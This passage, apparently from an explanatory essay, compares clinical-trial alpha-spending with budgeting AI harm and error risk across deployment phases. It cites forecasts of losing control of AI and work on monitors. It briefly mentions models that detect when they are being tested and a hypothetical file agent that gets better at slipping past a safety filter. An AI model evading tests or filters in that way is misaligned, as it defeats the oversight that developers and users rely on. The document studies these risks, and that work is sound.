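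In Gan's main scenario, which relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a regulator caps the combined hazard from three companies at about 0.049 a month. If nobody did any safety research, the most capable model would have an operating hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would arrive in about 11 days on average. Meeting the cap requires cutting this hazard 57-fold, or halving it 5.8 times. Even with all available computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

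The scenario also has a deadline of 30 months, because too long a delay would let a rival catch up. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the reduction would take at least 34 months. The regulator then could not keep both promises, no matter how it divided the permitted hazard among the months. Trial statisticians don't face this difficulty, because they can always set a critical value high enough to meet a given alpha.

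Pausing also affects the two budgets differently. A trial spends no alpha when its monitoring board does not meet. In Gan's model, a pause in AI development removes the hazard from new capabilities, but the hazard from the AI model already operating continues.

A harm budget can still work much like an alpha-spending schedule if the operator can calculate the risk of each action beforehand. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents such a system for self-driving vehicles. At each step, the planner looks for a sequence of actions whose estimated collision risk fits within the remaining budget. It takes the first action, then subtracts from the budget both the chance of a collision from that action and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop immediately afterwards. It then adds a small fixed allowance for the next step. If no acceptable plan exists,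 the vehicle makes the emergency stop, whose risk has already been subtracted.

If the budget starts at ρ₀ and grows by r at each step, the probability of a collision over T steps is at most

ρ₀ + rT.

The researchers tested the planner in two driving simulations and demonstrated it on a real heavy truck. Their guarantee assumes that the models of how other road users move have been validated separately. They also count a stationary vehicle as safe, so the planner always has a fallback. A company running the file agent would need comparable estimates of what each command might destroy, and a way to stop halfway through a job without leaving the customer's files in a worse state.

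### How false approvals add to the chance of harm

A developer can control δ precisely but is likely to care more about B. Suppose that every version meeting the standard has a probability of harm of at most τ per task, whatever has happened so far, and that the system performs N tasks over the period. If harm occurs, then either at least one approved version fell short of the standard, or all of them met it and harm occurred anyway. The first has a probability of at most δ. The second has a probability of at most Nτ, by adding up the tasks. Therefore

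P(harm) ≤ δ + Nτ.

For the file agent, δ is 0.05, N is 1,000,000 and τ is 10⁻⁷, so the limit is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

Suppose the company wants to promise that the chance of harm for the year is at most 1%. With a conventional 5% error budget, this calculation can't support the promise even if τ is zero, because δ alone is five times B. The company could instead use an error budget of 0.5% and a standard of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per task, which contribute half a percentage point each. Both are much harder to meet, because a lower alpha requires stronger evidence from each test and a stricter standard requires evidence about rarer events.

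The mismatch is larger in industries with very low risk limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a United States aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Over a million flight-hours, that adds up to a 0.1% risk. A 5% chance of having wrongly certified the aircraft would add fifty times as much to the bound.

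The sum δ + Nτ is an upper limit. The true chance of harm may be much lower, because the sum counts every false approval as certain to cause harm, even when the version only narrowly misses the standard. If the company released only one version for all million tasks, and a bad version would wipe records at twice the permitted rate, the chance of harm would be at most 10.5%. The 15% figure is higher because it allows for bad versions of any severity.

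The limit is also pessimistic about what the developer proposes. A false approval requires an unsafe proposal as well as a mistaken test. The proof by Wu and colleagues contains both, but the final theorem replaces the chance that a proposal fails the standard with 1, its largest possible value. If that chance is πₖ for the k-th proposal, and the tester fixes the αₖ in advance, then

P(at least one false approval) ≤ π₁α₁ + π₂α₂ + π₃α₃ + ….

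The limit on harm is 15% if every proposal is unsafe. If only one in ten is unsafe, the file agent's 5% error budget contributes just 0.5%, and the limit falls to 10.5%.

Relying on the lower figure is risky even for a developer with a good record, because the tester doesn't control π and has to estimate it, and it may rise over time. Once the easy improvements are gone, more of the remaining proposals may be bad, and a developer who selects candidates for high early test scores may favour those that merely look good. Wu and colleagues' version needs no estimate of π and holds even if every proposal is bad.

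The share of unsafe proposals has an even larger effect on how far to trust an approval. Suppose a test passes 5% of unsafe versions and 80% of safe ones. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, fewer than 1% of approved versions are unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, 36% of approved versions are. The test's false-approval rate is 5% in both cases, so that rate doesn't mean an approved version is 95% likely to be safe.

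### Survival does not restore the budget

Suppose the file agent has run for half the year without wiping any records, and the company has used 5 percentage points of a 10% harm budget. The company has only 5 points left for the second half, even though nothing went wrong, because the promise covers the whole year, including the chance that harm would occur in the first half.

Let s be the probability of harm in the first part of the period, and r the probability of harm in the rest, given that none has occurred so far. The probability of harm at some point is

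s + (1 − s)r.

For this to be no more than B, r can be at most

(B − s) / (1 − s).

With B at 10% and s at 5%, the company has 5.26% left, slightly more than the 5% in the original plan, because the second half matters only if the first passes without harm. If the company gave itself a new 10%, the total chance of harm would be 5% + 95% × 10%, or 14.5%. If the company knows only an upper limit on s, it can use that limit in the formula and still keep its promise.

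In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) use the conditional probability r in planning for robots and call it execution risk. After each safe step, this is the probability of failure in the rest of the mission. Their example is an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, where a collision could end the mission. In *RAO*, Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) had already derived execution risk systematically for robots that can't fully observe their surroundings.

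Clinical trials follow the same formula. A trial with Pocock-type spending and a total alpha of 5% has spent about 3.1% by the halfway point. If it has not stopped by then, that 3.1% is not restored, and the chance of a false positive in the second half is (0.05 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031), or about 2%.

Survival does provide evidence about the risk. If the agent performs a million independent tasks without wiping any records, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of wiping is below about three in a million. That limit is thirty times the permitted rate, so a harmless year is weak evidence that the agent met the standard. If stronger evidence showed that the early stages were safer than the company had assumed, the company could correct its estimate of s downward, but it would need to allow for the chance that the evidence was misleading.

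### Limits that renew

A limit of 1% a year is much looser than a limit of 1% over a century, because yearly risks add up. If each year carries the full 1%, the chance of harm within a hundred years is about 63%. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has suggested a cap of 1% existential risk per month for each leading AI company. Treated as a hazard of 0.01 a month, this cap permits a risk of about 11% a year for one company and about 30% for three companies whose risks are independent.

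Plans that obey the same monthly ceiling can also differ widely in total risk. In Gan's scenario the ceiling is 0.049, and a hazard that stayed at that level for all 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan examines a plan in which the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then resumes development at the original pace. Under this plan the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end, and the total risk is about 8%. A regulator who wants the lower figure has to limit the total risk as well as the monthly hazard.

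Renewing a risk allowance can cause the total to exceed its limit even within a single fixed period. Planners for robots and vehicles often plan a certain number of steps ahead, take the first step, and then make a new plan. Suppose an engineer wants a total collision risk of 1% over 1,000 steps and uses 20-step plans. Each plan covers a fiftieth of the journey, so the engineer allows it a fiftieth of the risk, or 0.02%. Huang and colleagues show that a planner may assign all of this to the first step, then do the same with a new 0.02% in the next plan. In the worst case, the total risk reaches 20%. Their own planner avoids this by subtracting the risk it has already taken.

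An AI developer could fall into the same pattern by forecasting a system's risk for the year ahead every month and approving the system whenever the forecast is below 1%. Each forecast might be correct, but almost all of the risk it covers could fall in the first month. Twelve such months, each with a risk of almost 1%, would bring the risk for the year to about 11%.

Renewable limits can still be reasonable, especially if the rate is very low and the activity keeps producing benefits. In another example from Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant that ran at the upper limit for sixty years would accumulate a risk of about 0.6%. A limit on total risk is awkward for a system with no planned end, which must become safer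 and safer or eventually stop.

### Published thresholds and budgets for AI

Numerical risk limits for AI predate these proposals for rationing them over time. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues described a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They found that leading AI companies did not seem to have such limits. The companies instead used capability thresholds, which require extra precautions once a model can do certain things. At a summit in South Korea earlier that year, 16 companies committed to set thresholds for severe risks, but they could define them by capabilities, risk estimates or in other ways.

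Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they state directly how much danger is too much and would stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. But because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable, the paper recommended that companies choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

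These thresholds apply to single decisions, such as whether to release a model. In one of the paper's examples, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon with a model's help. If the company applied that threshold to ten releases and each reached the limit, the increases could add up to about 0.1%. To turn the threshold into a budget, the company would have to track how much risk remained and deduct each release's increase from it.

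*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that divides an allowance over time. The system monitors how a deployed AI interacts with the world, estimates its risk, and restricts it when the estimates are too high. Risk here means expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The paper divides this risk among the AI's datasets, hardware and models, and sets a separate budget for each. The aim is to keep the probability that any of the three risks exceeds its budget during the next T steps to at most δ. This δ is the allowance, and the simplest version divides it equally, so each component receives δ/(3T) at each step. With δ at 5% and T at 100, that is about 0.017%.

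This is an even spending schedule, but it spends the allowed chance of exceeding a risk budget, not the budget itself. Each budget is a level that the risk should not exceed at any time, and operating the system doesn't use it up. A system could stay within all three budgets forever and still cause harm. The guarantee also covers only the next T steps, and each new step starts a new period with its own δ, so it doesn't limit the chance of exceeding a budget at some point in the system's lifetime.

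Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their monitor cannot observe the three risks directly. The guarantee with even shares holds only if the monitor's probability estimates are off by no more than one share, which is 0.017% in the example above. Another theorem shows that the chance of exceeding a budget is at most the probability that the risk is too high while the monitor's rating looks acceptable, plus the probability that the rating itself is too high. As with δ + Nτ, the chance of a mistaken assessment uses up part of the allowance and leaves less for the system's actual behaviour.

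### What the analogy assumes

To ration harm with an alpha-spending schedule, someone must be able to measure the probability of harm before it occurs. A trial's designers calculate alpha from the null hypothesis and the test, so they never have to estimate it from past disasters. For AI, estimates of the most serious risks vary widely. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of losing control during rapid AI development, but also cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These figures refer to different events and periods, but nobody could use any of them to check whether a company had spent 0.1% or 0.2% of a budget in a given month.

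Companies can measure near misses instead, as in the example of the file agent. A version that just meets both standards makes ten blocked attempts in 25,000 tasks and wipes records once in ten million tasks, so the filter misses about one attempt in 4,000. The company can estimate the chance of harm from the weekly count only if it knows this ratio and the ratio stays the same. A new version that makes fewer attempts but is better at getting past the filter would look safer while being more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

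An error budget for approvals avoids part of this problem, because the tester needs only a valid test of a stated standard, which can be easy to measure, such as accuracy on a set of tasks. But the term Nτ then no longer refers to serious harm, and the developer needs a separate argument connecting accuracy to safety.

The analogy also requires test conditions to match conditions of use. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite assessment can't rule out an attacker who waits until a system passes before interfering with it. This can happen even when the test works as designed, because its guarantee covers only the period of assessment. Models that detect signs of testing weaken the premise further. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute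 (AISI), reports that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening.

Even an ordinary mismatch between testing and deployment can badly weaken the guarantee. Suppose the file agent meets its standard in testing, but customers' computers are messier than the test machines and the rate of wiped records is ten times higher. The term Nτ rises from 0.1 to 1, and the limit on the chance of harm becomes meaningless. Stricter approval tests would not help, because they would still measure the risk on machines unlike the customers'. Continued monitoring could help if its signals still reflected the risk in the new conditions.

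Finally, a spending schedule treats every unit of the budget as equivalent. This is reasonable in a trial, because a false positive at any look leads to the same mistaken conclusion about the same treatment, but harms from AI differ in kind and size. Expected harm, as Banerjee and Raju use it, puts these harms on one scale, so a 10% chance of losing one customer's records counts the same as a 0.1% chance of losing a hundred customers' records. Many people would consider the second worse, particularly if the larger loss could put a customer out of business or endanger lives. Limits in other industries sometimes depend on who is at risk. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

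The acceptable risk may also depend on the benefit of taking it. Ayton and Williams argue that a mission's designers will accept a higher chance of failure for a larger expected reward, although each further increase in reward justifies less additional risk. Their method therefore allows the limit on risk to rise with the expected reward. By contrast, a trial's alpha normally stays the same whether the drug promises a small improvement or a cure.

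A false approval can also do more harm at one stage of a release than at another. Suppose a bad version of the file agent wipes records once in 100,000 tasks, a hundred times the permitted rate. If the company wrongly approves it for the first stage, it will perform 1,000 tasks and have about a 1% chance of causing harm. If the company wrongly approves it for the last stage, it will perform 900,000 tasks and can be expected to wipe records nine times. The schedule in the table allows the same 1.25% chance of a false approval at each of these stages.

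The company could correct for this by weighting each αₖ by wₖ, the chance that a bad version would cause harm if approved for that stage. It would then require

w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + w₃α₃ + w₄α₄ + Nτ ≤ B.

With this rate for bad versions, w is about 0.01 in the first stage and almost 1 in the last, so the same error rate uses about a hundred times as much of the harm budget in the last stage. Before it has released a bad version, the company has to estimate how dangerous one would be so that it can set the weights.

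## Early or late spending across the phases of AI deployment

Developers often release an AI system in phases, first to their own staff, then to a limited group of customers, then to everyone. Suppose the three phases last equally long. The values of a spending function at t = 1/3, 2/3 and 1 determine each phase's share of whatever budget the developer is rationing.

The Pocock-type formula spends ln(1 + 1.718/3), or 45.3%, of the budget by the end of internal use and ln(1 + 1.718 × 2/3), or 76.3%, by the end of limited release. The three phases therefore receive about 45%, 31% and 24%.

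For the O'Brien-Fleming type with a total of 0.05, z is 1.96. At the end of the first phase, z/√(1/3) is 3.39. A standard normal variable lies further than that from zero with probability 0.00069, so 1.4% of the budget has been used. At the end of the second phase, z/√(2/3) is 2.40 and the probability is 0.0164, so 32.8% has been used. The three phases therefore receive about 1%, 31% and 67% of the budget.

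### A shape that depends on the size of the budget

The Pocock-type formula multiplies a fixed curve by the total, so the share spent by any given time is the same for every budget. In the O'Brien-Fleming-type formula, the shares change with the budget because z depends on the total.

| Schedule | Total budget | Internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock type | any | 45% | 31% | 24% |
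| O'Brien-Fleming type | 5% | 1.4% | 31.4% | 67.2% |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 1% | 0.08% | 16.0% | 83.9% |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 0.1% | 0.001% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | almost nothing | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The random walk behind the formula must reach a height of 1.96 when the total is 5%, and 4.89 when the total is one in a million. Few random walks reach 4.89, and those that do usually take nearly all the available time.

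The O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function suits a test statistic that behaves like a random walk towards a fixed boundary, but the chance that an AI system causes an accident doesn't behave that way. If a developer applied the function to a harm budget of one in a million, internal use would be allowed a risk of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which would in effect forbid the first phase for reasons unrelated to the system. A late-weighted schedule for a small budget can instead use a family whose shares don't depend on the total. Across the three phases, the power family with ρ = 3 gives 4%, 26% and 70%, and the Hwang-Shih-DeCani family with γ = −4 gives 5%, 20% and 75%.

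How a developer measures t can matter as much as which spending function it chooses. The file agent described earlier had completed 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of its tasks by the end of its first, second, third and fourth stages. If its developer measures t in tasks, even the front-loaded Pocock-type function leaves 84% of the budget for the last stage.

### Approvals

The case for late spending in trials rests partly on the quality of early evidence. The University of Washington slides add that staff may not yet understand the protocol early in a trial. The slides also note that a trial's power is at least the power of its final test alone, which gives a simple way to see how much power early spending can lose.

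Suppose a developer tests one version of a system at the end of each of three phases, using all the evidence so far, and the version is good enough to pass a single final test 90% of the time. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the final critical value is 2.004, and the version would pass the final test 89% of the time. With Pocock's boundary, the critical value is 2.289, and the version would pass 83% of the time. But the version has about a 34% chance of passing after the first phase under Pocock's boundary, compared with about 5% under O'Brien-Fleming.

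If the developer mainly wants the right final decision, late spending is the better choice here, because the final test keeps nearly all its statistical power. Early spending becomes attractive when each month of delay deprives people of something valuable, as when patients in a trial's control group go without an effective drug.

This reasoning assumes that every phase tests the same version of a system and adds to the evidence about it. Developers usually revise a system between phases, so each gate tests a different version on fresh data. There is then no special reason to reserve error budget for the last test. Doing so makes the first gate harder to pass without improving a later decision about the same version.

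Suppose the standard is no more than one failure per 1,000 tasks, and a version passes if it completes a set number of test tasks without failing. An error rate of αₖ requires about 1,000 × ln(1/αₖ) test tasks. Suppose also that a version that does not meet the standard would have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm in internal use, 1% in limited release and 10% in general release. The table shows four ways to divide an error budget of 5%. The last column is the sum of each αₖ times the corresponding chance of harm.

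| Division of the error budget | Test tasks: internal use | Test tasks: limited release | Test tasks: general release | Harm from false approvals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 7,300 | 4,200 | 3,400 | 0.35% |
| Even | 4,100 | 4,100 | 4,100 | 0.19% |
| Pocock type | 3,800 | 4,200 | 4,400 | 0.14% |
| In inverse proportion to harm | 3,100 | 5,400 | 7,700 | 0.014% |

The O'Brien-Fleming type requires the most evidence before the developer's staff may use the system and the least before the whole public may. The division in the bottom row gives the phases about 90%, 9% and 1% of the error budget, so that each contributes equally to the chance of harm. Compared with the even division, it needs about a third more testing in total and cuts the harm from false approvals to about a fourteenth. For any given limit on that harm, it requires the fewest test tasks.

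However, delay deprives people of the system's benefits, and this loss is usually greatest at the last gate, where the most people are waiting. If dₖ is the loss from delaying phase k by one test task, and wₖ is again the chance that a bad version causes harm there, the total loss from delay is smallest when αₖ is proportional to dₖ/wₖ. When the loss from delay and the harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, they cancel out and the even division is best. Early spending is better if the potential harm grows faster than the benefit of access, and late spending if it grows more slowly.

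### Alarms

A developer who spends the false-alarm budget early can halt a faulty system while few people are using it. Suppose a sound version produces four warning signs on average during internal use, and a faulty one produces twelve. If the total chance of a false alarm is set at 5%, a Pocock-type schedule allots 2.3% to this phase, so the developer can halt the system at nine warnings and catches the faulty version about 85% of the time. An O'Brien-Fleming-type schedule allots only 0.07%, so the developer has to wait for thirteen warnings and catches the faulty version about 42% of the time.

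Early false alarms also do little harm, because halting an internal test inconveniences only a few employees. A halt during general release may disrupt thousands of businesses, but the monitor then has far more data. If a sound version averages 400 warnings in that phase, either schedule will catch one that averages 1,200. Early spending somewhat reduces sensitivity to subtle faults. For a version that averages 440, the chance of detection is about 38% with the Pocock-type share and 55% with the O'Brien-Fleming type.

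In trials, a boundary for harm uses up a similar budget, the chance of stopping a harmless drug by mistake. Many trials make this boundary less strict than the one for benefit because the two mistakes have different consequences. If investigators wrongly announce a benefit, doctors will prescribe a useless drug to patients outside the trial. If they wrongly stop for harm, they may lose a good drug, but they don't expose anyone to a bad one. A sponsor can also have good reason to stop giving people a drug without proof that it kills them.

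Trial software often has a lower boundary for futility, which stops trials that are unlikely to succeed and is different from a boundary for harm. The gsDesign manual, in *Spending functions*, describes a default futility boundary that spends the allowed chance of giving up on a drug that works. This boundary spends more of its total early than the default boundary for benefit does, with shares of about 15%, 29% and 56% over three equal phases.

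### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The arrhythmia trial shows how much an early boundary for harm can matter. Regulators had approved the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of death after a heart attack. According to the University of Washington slides, doctors were so convinced that the drugs would save lives that some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. The investigators proposed a one-sided 5% test, which could find a benefit but not a harm. The monitoring board recommended testing for benefit at 2.5% instead, and later added a test for harm at 2.5%.

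The board approved this plan in September 1988 and then looked at the results without knowing which group was taking the drugs. It next met in April 1989. The table shows the sudden deaths and cardiac arrests in each group.

| Meeting | Placebo | Active drug | z | Critical value for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | 3 of 576 patients | 19 of 571 patients | −3.43 | −3.22 |
| April 1989 | 13 | 35 | −3.22 | −2.97 |

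The September result would have crossed the boundary, but the board had only just adopted the plan and no boundary was yet in force. The board decided not to stop the trial, whichever group was on placebo. By April another 16 patients on the drugs and 10 on placebo had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest. The board then asked which group was which, and learned that the drugs were doing harm. It checked whether someone had mislabelled the pills, whether the groups had differed from the start, and whether the harm was confined to one kind of patient. None of these explained the result.

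A late-weighted boundary would have let the trial continue. The board was spending half its error evenly over the trial, so it had a usable amount by April. If April had been the first look, an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary with 2.5% for harm would have required a z of about −5.5, and a Pocock-type boundary about −2.5. At the same rate of harm, the trial would have reached the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary after about 80 events instead of 48.

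The board stopped encainide and flecainide, which seemed to be responsible, and let the trial continue with moricizine. For this second stage, it set alpha at 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit. It also added a two-week comparison with placebo while doctors adjusted each patient's dose. By the end of July 1991, there had been 3 events on placebo and 15 on moricizine in that comparison, and the trial ended.

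According to the slides, a trial can never rule out harm in advance, and boards should know which group is receiving the treatment. Both lessons apply to AI monitoring. A team that is confident in a new version may test only for improvement, and if its results are labelled only X and Y, it may delay a decision that would be obvious if it knew which version was which. The trial also shows the risk of relying on proxies such as the file agent's blocked commands, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but still caused harm.

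### Arguments for taking risk early

Weaker systems plausibly cause smaller accidents, which is one argument for accepting more danger early. But this doesn't by itself justify giving them a larger share of the harm budget B, which counts only the probability of harm. They deserve a larger share only if B treats small and large accidents alike, or if their use brings more benefit per unit of risk.

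Another argument is that early use teaches developers how to make later systems safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this case for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, which would justify treating present systems with great caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an earlier post, OpenAI reported that deploying its language models taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that the misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

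The argument depends on lessons from one system applying to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports iterative deployment for present systems but thinks the company relies too heavily on progress being steady. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he expects abrupt changes after which old precautions stop working. The same increase in capability may defeat a safeguard and make its failure far more dangerous. He concludes that iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

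The two sides also disagree about the history of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI attributes its initial refusal to release the full model to its old view that AI progress would be discontinuous. Mowshowitz regards the refusal as sensible iterative deployment, in which the company tested whether the model was dangerous while it could still switch the model off. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of OpenAI's post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

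Even if the lessons do carry over, a developer should spend risk only on lessons it can't learn more safely. OpenAI suggests testing more dangerous future models in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Each option could provide some of the same knowledge while using less of the risk budget.

### Arguments for saving it

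Safeguards may improve while a developer waits. If better monitoring halves the danger of each task, the same risk allowance covers twice as many tasks. The case for waiting assumes that safeguards improve faster than systems become more dangerous, and that someone does the necessary research in the meantime.

In Gan's scenario, danger grows faster. Over 18 months of full-speed development, the hazard of losing control rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, even though the developer keeps accumulating safety knowledge. By the scenario's formulas, the three six-month thirds carry about 3%, 8% and 89% of the total hazard. This split is weighted more towards the end than the O'Brien-Fleming-type function is with a 5% budget. It follows from the scenario's assumptions about how fast capabilities improve, and nobody chose it as the best way to divide the risk.

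The danger in that last third would be unacceptable even with a large final allowance. At the final rate, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70%. If the harm is also irreversible, developers can't use the accident to correct the next release. Late spending therefore makes sense only for risk that brings a large benefit. Because most of the danger arrives late, developers have reason to reduce it rather than set aside a larger allowance for it.

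A developer may also save some of its allowance in case a future system turns out to be especially valuable. The strength of this argument depends on how the benefit changes with the risk, so judging it requires a rule for comparing the phases.

### The marginal-benefit rule

Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the risks taken in the three phases, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the benefits they make possible. The developer wants to maximise

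b₁(r₁) + b₂(r₂) + b₃(r₃), subject to r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = B.

Suppose a little more risk would produce more benefit in general release than in limited release. The developer can then gain by moving some allowance from limited to general release, without changing the total. If each additional unit of risk brings less benefit than the one before, the developer should keep moving it until the benefit of the next unit is the same everywhere:

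b₁′(r₁) = b₂′(r₂) = b₃′(r₃),

where b′ is the additional benefit per additional unit of risk. A phase receives nothing if even its first unit is worth less than this common value. If benefits don't diminish at all, the whole budget goes to the phase with the highest benefit per unit.

Suppose, for example, that the benefit of each phase is v√r, so that doubling the benefit takes four times the risk. The additional benefit per unit of risk is then v/(2√r). This is equal across phases when √r is proportional to v, which means r is proportional to v². If v is 1 for internal use, 2 for limited release and 3 for general release, the risks are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, or 7%, 29% and 64% of the total.

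The table compares the total benefit of this division with that of the standard schedules.

| Schedule | Shares | Benefit relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal benefit | 7%, 29%, 64% | 100% |
| O'Brien-Fleming type, B = 5% | 1%, 31%, 67% | 99% |
| Even | 33%, 33%, 33% | 93% |
| Pocock type | 45%, 31%, 24% | 87% |
| O'Brien-Fleming type, B = 10⁻⁶ | 0%, 0.2%, 99.8% | 83% |

The O'Brien-Fleming type does very well with a 5% budget, but only by coincidence. With a budget of one in a million and the same benefits, it does worse than the Pocock type. The even division loses only 7%, so a developer with little idea of the true benefits could reasonably start with it.

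### How learning, hazard and severity change the shares

These shares can change a lot with the assumptions about the systems. Suppose the lessons from internal use are worth twice as much to later phases as the use itself, and their value grows with risk in the same way. The effective v for internal use then rises from 1 to 3, and the shares become 41%, 18% and 41%.

A phase's allowance also depends on the hazard of each task, h. If the phase's benefit grows with the square root of the number of tasks, v is proportional to 1/√h. A system four times as hazardous therefore has half the v and a quarter of the allowance, before the shares are rescaled to add up to B.

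To account for severity, suppose the developer limits expected harm instead of the probability of an accident, and an accident in phase k causes harm sₖ. The marginal benefit must then be proportional to sₖ, so rₖ is proportional to (vₖ/sₖ)². If, compared with internal use, an accident is three times as severe in limited release and nine times as severe in general release, the original shares are exactly reversed.

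| Assumption | Internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| Valuable lessons from internal use | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Final system four times as hazardous per task | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| Final system a quarter as hazardous per task | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Accidents 1, 3 and 9 times as severe | 64% | 29% | 7% |

People who disagree about whether to spend the risk budget early or late therefore disagree largely about facts. Someone who expects safeguards to improve faster than danger grows should save most of the budget for the last phase, while someone who expects the reverse should give that phase much less. The severity of a catastrophe such as human extinction is the same in every phase, so only the hazard and the benefit can change each phase's share of the budget.

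The same model can test the argument about keeping options open. Suppose the final system is equally likely to be four times as hazardous as in the original example or a quarter as hazardous, so v₃ is either 1.5 or 6. If the developer must fix all three shares at the start, internal use should receive 5.2%. If the developer will learn how hazardous the final system is after internal use and can then redivide the remaining allowance, the share falls only to 4.9%. The freedom to adjust raises the benefit of the remaining allowance by about 4%, but it gives little reason to cut early use. It would matter more if a developer expected to learn something that could rule out a phase.

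### Economic models of risk over time

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a similar question about technological progress as a whole. They examine when faster progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They plot the hazard rate over time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk, X. The probability of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X). Survival is possible only if X is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero.

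One simple model assumes that the hazard depends only on the current level of technology. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, which reduces the cumulative hazard if it is finite. Stopping progress leaves the hazard at its present level forever, which makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Faster progress may look reckless at the time because more dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but so does whatever comes after them.

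A second model adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When people are poor, they value more consumption over more safety, and the planner accepts growing danger. As they become richer, additional consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up more of it for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Survival is possible in this model only if the value of additional consumption falls fast enough as people get richer.

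Once safety spending begins, the planner follows a form of the marginal-benefit rule, giving up consumption until the last unit sacrificed is worth as much as the safety it buys. The total risk is a result of this calculation rather than a fixed B, and it depends on how much the planner values the future.

In the paper's example, the annual hazard is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 25 years before the peak contribute only about 8% of the remaining cumulative risk, and the long decline after it contributes the rest.

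The results are less clear if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, the pace of development doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping development reduces it. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, faster progress increases the risk unless safety policy responds strongly enough.

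Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their argument does not count against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is part of what eventually makes the future safe. They also assume that policy is optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one way policy could fall short of this: if the values of a transformative AI system become fixed before people recognise the danger, people may underestimate the risk and never take the necessary measures. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version (2025) concludes that the risk-minimising rate of progress is typically positive and may easily be high.

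Gan, by contrast, finds that a long pause at the start of rapid AI development greatly reduces the risk. In the main scenario, a twelve-month pause with more safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later starting date does better. In the first month of a pause, safety research even at its usual level removes about 0.12 from a cumulative hazard of 1.39, while the existing system adds only about 0.002. From about month 16 onward, a pause with the usual level of research increases the total risk, because the existing system is more dangerous by then and less development remains for the research to make safer.

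The two papers differ mainly on where safety comes from. In Gan's model, researchers can learn to make systems safer while capability stands still, so waiting helps. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models, safety comes from further technology or greater wealth, so stagnation only prolongs the danger. Their paper includes a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of the pace of technology, and speeding up technology enough makes catastrophe certain when survival would otherwise have been possible.

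Gan's preference for an early pause also depends on early lessons staying useful. If half of safety knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, and research on the strongest systems is three times as productive as research on the first ones, the best time to begin the pause shifts from immediately to about month nine. The later pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

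## Error budgets for an endless series of AI updates

A spending function needs a planned end, which a developer who keeps revising a model doesn't have. An early attempt to budget errors without a planned end came from medicine, where regulators had to decide how freely manufacturers could update software that reads scans and blood tests.

### Updates to medical software

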